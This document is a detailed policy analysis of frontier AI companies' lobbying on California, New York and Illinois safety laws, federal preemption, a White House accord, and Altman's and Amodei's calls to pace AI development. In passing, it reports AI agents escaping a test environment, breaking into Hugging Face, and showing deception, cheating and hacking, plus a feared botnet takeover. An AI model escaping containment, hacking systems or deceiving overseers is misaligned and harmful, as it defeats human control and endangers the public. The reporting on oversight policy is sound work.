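In his reply, Kwon also described OpenAI as one of only a few labs that test their models with CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center. If Calvin described the letter correctly, OpenAI asked for a waiver that would have covered OpenAI itself, allowing it to meet its obligations to California through an arrangement it already had.

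Lehane's claim has some basis in the final text. SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, but only if California has designated that standard as equivalent or stricter. This is far narrower than a full waiver. In the passage Calvin quoted, Lehane also did not identify any wording that came from OpenAI. Kwon can fairly say that OpenAI never formally opposed the bill, but saying it "worked to improve" the bill is misleading if OpenAI's main request was to be excused from it.

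### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The changes brought its definitions and thresholds close to those of SB 53, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

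The original version also required outside audits. Industry opposition got this requirement removed, according to a Transformer article reprinted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). No frontier company appears to have publicly asked for the removal in its own name, because trade associations did most of the arguing. The opponents included the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Tech:NYC, which both represent Google and Meta. Another was the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported.

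Google and Meta did not publicly distance themselves from these campaigns, although a member does not necessarily agree with everything its association says. Both companies benefited from the weaker text without having to defend it.

Anthropic took no formal position while legislators debated the bill, although Jack Clark, the co-founder who led its policy work, criticized it. OpenAI took no public position during the debate, but in 2026 it praised the law as a model for other states and cited its own collaboration with New York lawmakers. By then Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, had spent millions of dollars opposing the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

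### Illinois: a liability shield and an audit law

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. The protection would not have covered harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

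Suppose a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 200 people. If the developer had published a protocol and followed it, the victims' families would have to prove that it had acted recklessly or intentionally, not just carelessly, to win damages. The bill required the protocol to cover subjects such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no standard for how good either had to be.

SB 3444 reverses the arrangement Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, under which a developer with a poor protocol would be more likely to be liable after a catastrophe. Under SB 3444, a developer with a poor protocol could escape liability as long as it followed that protocol.

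A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. The second option resembles the waiver that Calvin says OpenAI requested in California.

Two legal scholars criticized the approach, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Gabriel Weil of Touro University called it "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent would be very hard to prove in AI cases. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

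Anthropic supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with child protection. Munis reported that the bill would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

In May, after criticism from outsiders and some of its own employees, OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, which Miller quotes via Transformer, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken the company's being "silent" on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

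This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 required developers to publish a protocol only if they wanted the safe harbor, and it set no penalty for a developer that published nothing. Without the safe harbor, the bill would have contained almost nothing to support. The Senate sent the bill back to a committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and it went no further.

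OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another bill, SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check their compliance
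- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers

Under SB 315, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, but it preserves every right they have under existing law, including the ordinary negligence claims that SB 3444 would have taken away from victims.

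*Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in the negotiations. The child-protection rules were dropped during the talks. State senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, attributed her change of approach to "recommendations and red lines" in the talks. It is unclear whose red lines they were. Anthropic had supported a version with child protection, so it seems a less likely source than other participants.

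The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, five senators voted against it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Google, Meta and xAI have no recorded position on either Illinois bill. NetChoice, a trade association that includes Google and Meta, testified against SB 315.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 matters because the bill requires audits, and industry opponents had removed an audit requirement from the New York bill. But endorsing it was a smaller concession than supporting SB 1047 would have been. OpenAI already had to meet similar requirements in California and New York, so SB 315 added fairly little apart from the audits.

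### Whether the companies' reasons fit the bills

Cost is the weakest of the companies' objections. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and most of SB 315's duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. SB 315's maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.01% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Anthropic argued that SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline would distract the people trying to deal with an incident. SB 315 has the same deadline, but the first report needs only a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the developer can add to it later. This answers most of the complaint, and Anthropic supported SB 315.

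The objection to vague duties was stronger in 2024. The original SB 1047 required developers to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written, and let the state sue them if their precautions fell short. A company could not have known in advance what would satisfy the law. SB 53 and SB 315 mostly avoid this problem by holding companies to frameworks they write themselves.

NetChoice (2026) complained that SB 315 relied on undefined terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and "meaningful human oversight". The text that the Senate sent to the House does not contain the first phrase, but uses "catastrophic risk" and defines it at length. It uses "meaningful human oversight" once, without defining it.

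Opponents of SB 315 had a better case on audits. One witness said the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues" this session* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. SB 315 does tell auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and AI safety has few. But the auditor's main task is to check whether a company followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI sees this as a limitation, because a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still release something dangerous.

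OpenAI's warning about a patchwork of state laws did not fit SB 1047 well, since no other state had a comparable law. A patchwork could have formed if other states had then passed different rules, but so far states have mostly copied each other. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, although their reporting deadlines differ and only Illinois requires an annual audit. SB 315 also lets a developer follow federal rules instead, provided they are at least as strict and include audits.

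The preference for federal law is harder to judge, because a company can hold it sincerely and also use it to delay. Anthropic agreed in 2024 that Washington might be the best place to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked on his first day back in office, and to three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. As OpenAI described them, the bills would have backed a federal safety institute, widened access to research resources and supported AI education. None would have placed duties on developers like those in SB 1047.

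The blogger jeanne-s argues that OpenAI's position is impossible to disprove, since "every concrete proposal is the wrong one". jeanne-s also notes that OpenAI's 2026 policy plan asks governments for auditing and incident reporting, both of which SB 1047 would have required. The criticism fits OpenAI's record up to the spring of 2026 fairly well, with its support for SB 315 as the main exception. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore that state laws were helping create "a de facto nationwide approach" without federal action. Kwon could have made the same argument for SB 1047 two years earlier. OpenAI still wants preemption, but it no longer treats the lack of a federal law as a reason to oppose every state bill.

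### Positions on record

In the table, "silent" means that the company has no position on record in its own name, even if a trade association took one.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sought changes | Silent | Sought changes | Sought changes | Silent |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed unless amended | Opposed (registered as "concerns") | Supported (Musk personally) |
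| SB 53 (California, law) | Sought changes | Supported | Silent | Silent until it passed, then mildly supportive | Silent |
| RAISE Act (New York, law) | Silent during the debate, later supported | Silent (Clark critical) | Silent (trade groups opposed) | Silent (trade groups opposed) | Silent |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, shelved) | Supported, then disavowed the liability shield | Opposed | Silent | Silent | Silent |
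| SB 315 (Illinois, law) | Supported | Supported | Silent (trade group opposed) | Silent (trade group opposed) | Silent |

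## The push for federal rules that override state laws

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law in 2026, but it still wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a national one. Most of the industry has wanted preemption in some form since early 2025, and Congress has repeatedly failed to pass it. The companies disagree about what should replace the state laws, and some have been willing to accept no replacement.

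### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. AI companies that ask for preemption generally want a ceiling. A president alone cannot override state laws. He or she can issue an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue a state or agencies to withhold grants, but the state law stays in force unless Congress or a court overturns it.

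The effect of preempting a state law depends on what replaces it. For example, New York and Illinois require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If a model got out of its test environment and into another organization's computers, and the incident were serious enough for all three laws to apply, the developer would have to meet both deadlines unless a federal law replaced them.

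- **An equal federal standard.** The developer must tell a federal agency within 72 hours or pay a similar fine. It files one report instead of three, and officials find out just as fast. But the states can no longer enforce the duty themselves if the agency is short of staff or unwilling to act.
- **A weaker standard.** The developer has 30 days, or faces no fine. It can keep the incident from officials for weeks while other developers risk making the same mistake.
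- **Nothing.** Congress bars the states from enforcing their laws and creates no federal duty. The public finds out only if the developer volunteers the information, an employee leaks it or the victim notices.

A ban on state laws about developing models would override SB 53 but could leave a state's rules on children's chatbots in place, while a ban on all state AI regulation would override both. In March 2025 state legislatures were considering more than 781 AI bills, and federal preemption "could eliminate them instantly", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025).

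### The 2025 submissions to the White House

Early in 2025, the Trump administration asked for comments on a national AI plan. In its submission, OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the government and the private sector, and relief from "overly burdensome state laws", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with those laws.

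OpenAI proposed that companies work directly with the federal AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI, in exchange for relief from state AI regulation. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that part of the incentive "ought to be that you don't have to go through the state stuff", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*. Because working with the institute was voluntary, a company would have replaced legal duties with cooperation on terms it could negotiate. Few such duties existed at the time, since California had not yet passed SB 53.

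Google also made a submission in March, asking the government to preempt state laws on frontier models. In its submission, Anthropic asked for federal testing of models and tighter controls on chip exports, but did not ask for preemption.

The companies got only part of what they wanted. The US federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), the action plan that came out of the process in July, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, but it did not override any state law.

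### The moratorium in Congress

House Republicans had already tried to override state laws in May 2025, when the House passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The bill set no federal safety standard to replace the state rules, so it would have left no rules on incident reporting.

Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years fell apart, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Many Republicans, including governors and state attorneys general, had objected to the ban, as had child-safety groups and most Democrats.

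OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging senators to pass it. Anthropic opposed it. Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly, and that the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead and accepted that it could override state laws, so Anthropic was objecting to preemption without a replacement rather than to preemption itself. The proposed standard would also have required little change from Anthropic, since the company already published most of what it would require.

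Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn, aiming to attach preemption to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left preemption out of that bill too.

### What the White House could do without Congress

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also asked White House officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules.

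The White House's resulting proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (2026), is a set of recommendations that Congress has not enacted. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the dispute has meanwhile reached the courts, with Colorado's AI law as the test case.

The executive order did not stop states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may have discouraged other states.

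### The federal drafts of 2026

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

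The draft was a much better offer to the states than the moratorium. Its audits would be more frequent than the annual ones Illinois requires from 2028, and the states would get their powers back after three years unless Congress extended the ban. Other House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

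The White House and Congress were also discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in return for support for a child-safety law. There was no bill text by June 12, when a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) used the subpoena as an example of the enforcement powers that states could lose, though whether they would lose them depended on the bill's eventual wording.

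By September the main talks were in the Senate, between majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The senators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

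A federal power to block releases would go further than any of the three state laws. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

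Congress had not passed a general AI law by early December. Unfinished bills will lapse in January, when a new Congress begins with Democrats in control of both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) argues that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI changed its approach to the states. In a May 2026 Politico interview (copy posted by Encode), Lehane said the company wanted "a bunch of the big states to come together and mirror each other". If enough of them passed similar laws, they would create a national standard in practice, which Congress could later write into federal law. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". Politico called it a backup strategy and described the goal as safety laws "that the industry can live with".

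In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed a federal law modeled on the state laws and a larger role for CAISI. According to comments reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but could only "recommend mitigations", not "approve or block deployments". The federal law would override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks".

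In its 2025 submission, OpenAI had offered a voluntary partnership. It now supported compulsory testing and duties similar to those in SB 315. In the incident-reporting example, its position had moved from near the third case toward the first.

In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should copy three measures from each other: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. He warned that adding much else would lead to "policy creep", and said states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. He called the Obernolte–Trahan draft "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support", but did not endorse the whole bill.

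The plan risks freezing the standard. States could copy the existing template but would be discouraged from improving it, and once Congress adopted it, they could not tighten it at all. The Obernolte–Trahan draft limits this problem by letting its ban expire. Under a permanent ban, only Congress could update the rules, and it has struggled to write any.

Critics also see a contradiction in OpenAI's position. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts Lehane's praise for state laws with the $10 million that Leading the Future, a group OpenAI's president helped fund, spent on a campaign for preemption. OpenAI did not provide the money itself, and a person can consistently support state laws now and a federal replacement later. But a campaign to override the states reduces the pressure on Congress to match their laws, and reverse federalism depends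 on that pressure to produce a federal law worth having.

OpenAI has applied the approach beyond catastrophic risk. It negotiated over a California chatbot law named after a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law could become a national model. Forkast linked OpenAI's support for California's rules to the period after its models hacked Hugging Face, when the company had more reason to show that it accepted regulation.

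### Where the others stand

Anthropic has kept roughly to the position Amodei took in 2025. It donated to Public First Action, which opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic would therefore accept a national rule, but it wants to see that rule before Congress overrides state laws.

Google has asked for preemption since its 2025 submission, and Meta also favors national rules over state ones. Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to regulate the development of models and states to police harmful uses of AI within their borders. Its proposal would leave ordinary state laws on fraud or discrimination in place but remove laws like SB 53, which is meant to make developers take precautions before anyone is harmed. xAI has said little about preemption in its own name.

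### The White House accord

While Congress argued over a law, the administration turned to voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

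The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

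The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

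The accord creates no regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The administration could still embarrass a company or use other powers against it, as it did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. But those powers do not depend on the accord, and officials could decline to use them against a company they liked.

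The accord has some advantages over state law. It covers all five frontier companies and calls for outside auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them. A board committee that receives an auditor's findings may also act on them, if only because ignoring a written warning could look bad in a later lawsuit. But none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or the public about a safety incident. In the earlier example, the developer could comply with the accord by telling only its own board.

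The signatories disagreed about how much they had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. Until that happens, the accord supplements the state laws but is a poor substitute for them.

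### One rule or none

The case for one national rule is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a strict law in one large state can set the rules for people in all the others, who had no vote on it. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which would help it test for those dangers. And a federal agency could test a model before release, which none of the three state laws requires. A good federal law could therefore protect people better than the state laws do.

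This argument supports passing a federal law, but not removing state laws before one exists. The burden of the current patchwork is also modest because the three state laws are so similar, though it could grow if other states wrote conflicting rules.

People suspect that the companies want no rules at all mainly because, in 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported or lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban would not have replaced the safety duties it removed. Ten years is a long time in AI, even if a defender could call the ban a pause to give Congress time to act. A ban also takes effect at once, while a federal standard needs an agency, staff and money. Once state laws were blocked, the companies would have had much less reason to help Congress put a federal standard in place.

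The best evidence of a company's motives is what it supports when it can't have both uniform rules and light regulation. Anthropic passed this test in 2025 by opposing the moratorium, and OpenAI, Google and Meta failed it. OpenAI's record in 2026 is better, because it has asked for compulsory testing and audits and praised a draft that contains real duties. Its opposition to letting CAISI block a release counts less against it than its position on the moratorium does, since the state laws don't include that power either. Google and Meta have done less to offset their 2025 positions, and signing an accord with no penalties does little to change that.

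Illinois's SB 315 accepts federal rules in place of its own only if they are at least as strict. Congress could put the same condition on preemption, so that a state law gave way only once an equally strong federal duty was in force. Asking companies to support this would be a further test of whether they want one good rule, since a company that does would lose very little by agreeing. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted that condition in Illinois.

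## Public arguments and the dispute over risk warnings

Frontier AI companies make four main arguments to lawmakers. Executives mostly cite competition with China, the burden of differing state rules and the economic benefits of AI to argue for lighter regulation or more data centers. They cite the technology's dangers to argue for safety rules, and critics often suspect a commercial motive behind those warnings.

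### Competition with China

Sam Altman appealed to international rivalry when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said that an "American-led version of AI" must prevail over "an authoritarian one". He therefore argued for building more infrastructure, writing that "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it", and promoted Stargate, a $500 billion investment in American AI infrastructure. When senators asked how government approval of models before release would affect the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025).

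Anthropic's Dario Amodei shares the worry about China but wants different policies. In January 2026 he argued that democracies must outpace autocracies while avoiding catastrophe, and called for chip export controls and transparency rules, Semafor reported. In November he proposed combining regulation at home with more barriers against China. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants to deny China chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centers. He also wants better protection for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and a crackdown on distillation.

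The idea is that export controls lengthen the American lead and companies then use part of that lead to work on safety. If US developers were nine months ahead, a three-month delay would use up a third of their lead, but they might regain some of it if the controls slowed China. The delay would be riskier if China found ways around the controls. The controls would also benefit Anthropic commercially, because they hold back foreign rivals and make its models harder to copy.

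In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes governments that drop safety rules for fear of a rival power. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that a race without safeguards endangers everyone. Abiri considers the national security risks real but thinks they call for stronger rules.

The China argument deserves more weight the more a rule would slow developers down. Publishing a safety framework, as California requires, takes a large company so little effort that it could hardly decide a race, but a compulsory pause of several months might. The effect of requiring government approval would depend on how long the review took, since two weeks would cause little delay but two years could eliminate the whole lead over China.

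### State rules and economic benefits

OpenAI complained about differing state rules when it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and again in its 2025 submission to the White House. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that preemption "should be surgical" and leave states free to regulate subjects such as child safety and consumer protection. Complaints about differing state rules can therefore support either a broad ban on state laws or a narrow federal override.

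In his 2025 testimony, Altman also made an economic case for more chips, energy and data centers. He told senators that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold a year, that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that more investment would bring society further benefits.

Amodei cites the benefits of AI to argue against halting its development and for looser rules in medicine. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published alongside the company's framework, he notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the approval process. He wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. In the same essay, he warns that AI could cause lasting job losses. He suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and, if the losses are large and permanent, a basic income that could be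 funded partly by taxes on the relevant companies.

Economic benefit is a strong argument against stopping AI development altogether, but it has little bearing on disclosure laws like SB 53, which do not prevent companies from selling their models.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". He proposed a new agency, and licensing and testing requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing their models, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. GeekWire reported that he wanted the oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such systems, including OpenAI.

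Two years later Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). His written testimony proposed no safety law, and its one short paragraph on safety mentioned OpenAI's own testing. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift for Altman and some of the other executives, who urged senators to take a hands-off approach.

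The setting explains part of the change. The 2023 hearing was about oversight, while the 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", so senators asked different questions. Republicans had also taken control of the Senate and the White House. But a license that depends on testing before release is a form of prior government approval, so Altman was now rejecting something very close to his own proposal. He also predicted that AI would reach human level in many fields during President Trump's term. If he still believed what he had said in 2023 about increasingly powerful models, a shorter timeline should have made him more eager for safeguards.

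### Altman's return to safety in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Altman and other industry leaders said they supported pacing the technology, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In September, Altman backed Amodei's more detailed plan and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

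Two days later Altman welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", but said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that the company had begun writing "explicit safety cases" before training runs it expected to make its models much more capable. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that it is safe to go ahead. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman named two dangers, losing control of powerful systems and concentrating AI power among a few, and supported independent auditors.

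On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They said OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

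OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate but misses many capabilities. Training a model to work as an agent, for example, can make it much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. Constantin (2026) also pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two executives did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

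Altman's warnings are now at least as strong as they were in 2023, but he proposes a smaller role for the government. In 2023 he wanted an agency to license powerful models. In 2026 he wants labs to agree on limits and the government to set consistent requirements, and OpenAI's policy blueprint would not let federal testers block a release. In one decision in line with his warnings, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent escaped its test environment. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported.

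### Amodei's path to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei has asked for steadily stricter rules. In 2024 he asked California to let companies write their own safety protocols, and in 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws. In his June 2026 essay, he explained that nobody had known what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. In January 2026 he called the world "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 but still distanced himself from "doomerism", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

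By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities showed that such systems could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers:

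- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This was a large change for Anthropic, which in 2024 had objected to letting California sue a developer over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred.

In September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

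His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

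Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He does not mean halting training. He wrote that the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense" because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models show deception, cheating and hacking that researchers can study, so an extra year or two would be more useful now.

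Amodei rejected a slowdown when Anthropic was behind OpenAI and supports one now that it is ahead, as a skeptic could note. His reason for the change is that researchers can't study how a model cheats until it is able to cheat, which does not depend on which company is ahead.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or begin using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block internal training as well as public releases. The law would also require embedded evaluators, prevent full recursive self-improvement and limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

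Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It delayed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei acknowledged that this was much shorter than the 60 days he had previously called for (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

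### What the leaders now endorse

| Question | Sam Altman | Dario Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing progress | Supports pacing, but wants to keep building smarter AI | Supports pacing, but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" |
| Outside evaluators | Has promised to match Anthropic's commitment | Has begun working with them, and wants a law to require them |
| Government power to block a model | OpenAI's policy blueprint rejects it | Supports it, for internal training as well as releases |
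| Limit on AI development | Capability thresholds relative to people, which labs would agree on | A waiting period before new models can help build better ones, and a limit on progress across the industry |
| International policy | Shared safety standards between countries | Talks with China, combined with strict export controls |

Elon Musk also responded favorably to Amodei's September plan. That month, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which commits Google and Meta to outside auditors but not to slowing down.

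### The charge that fear is good for business

Skeptics have questioned the companies' warnings since at least 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a suspicion that labs were using fear as "a kind of backdoor marketing tactic". People who believe a chatbot could destroy humanity may also believe it is capable enough to do routine office work. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide to the technology, quotes Roose's remark.

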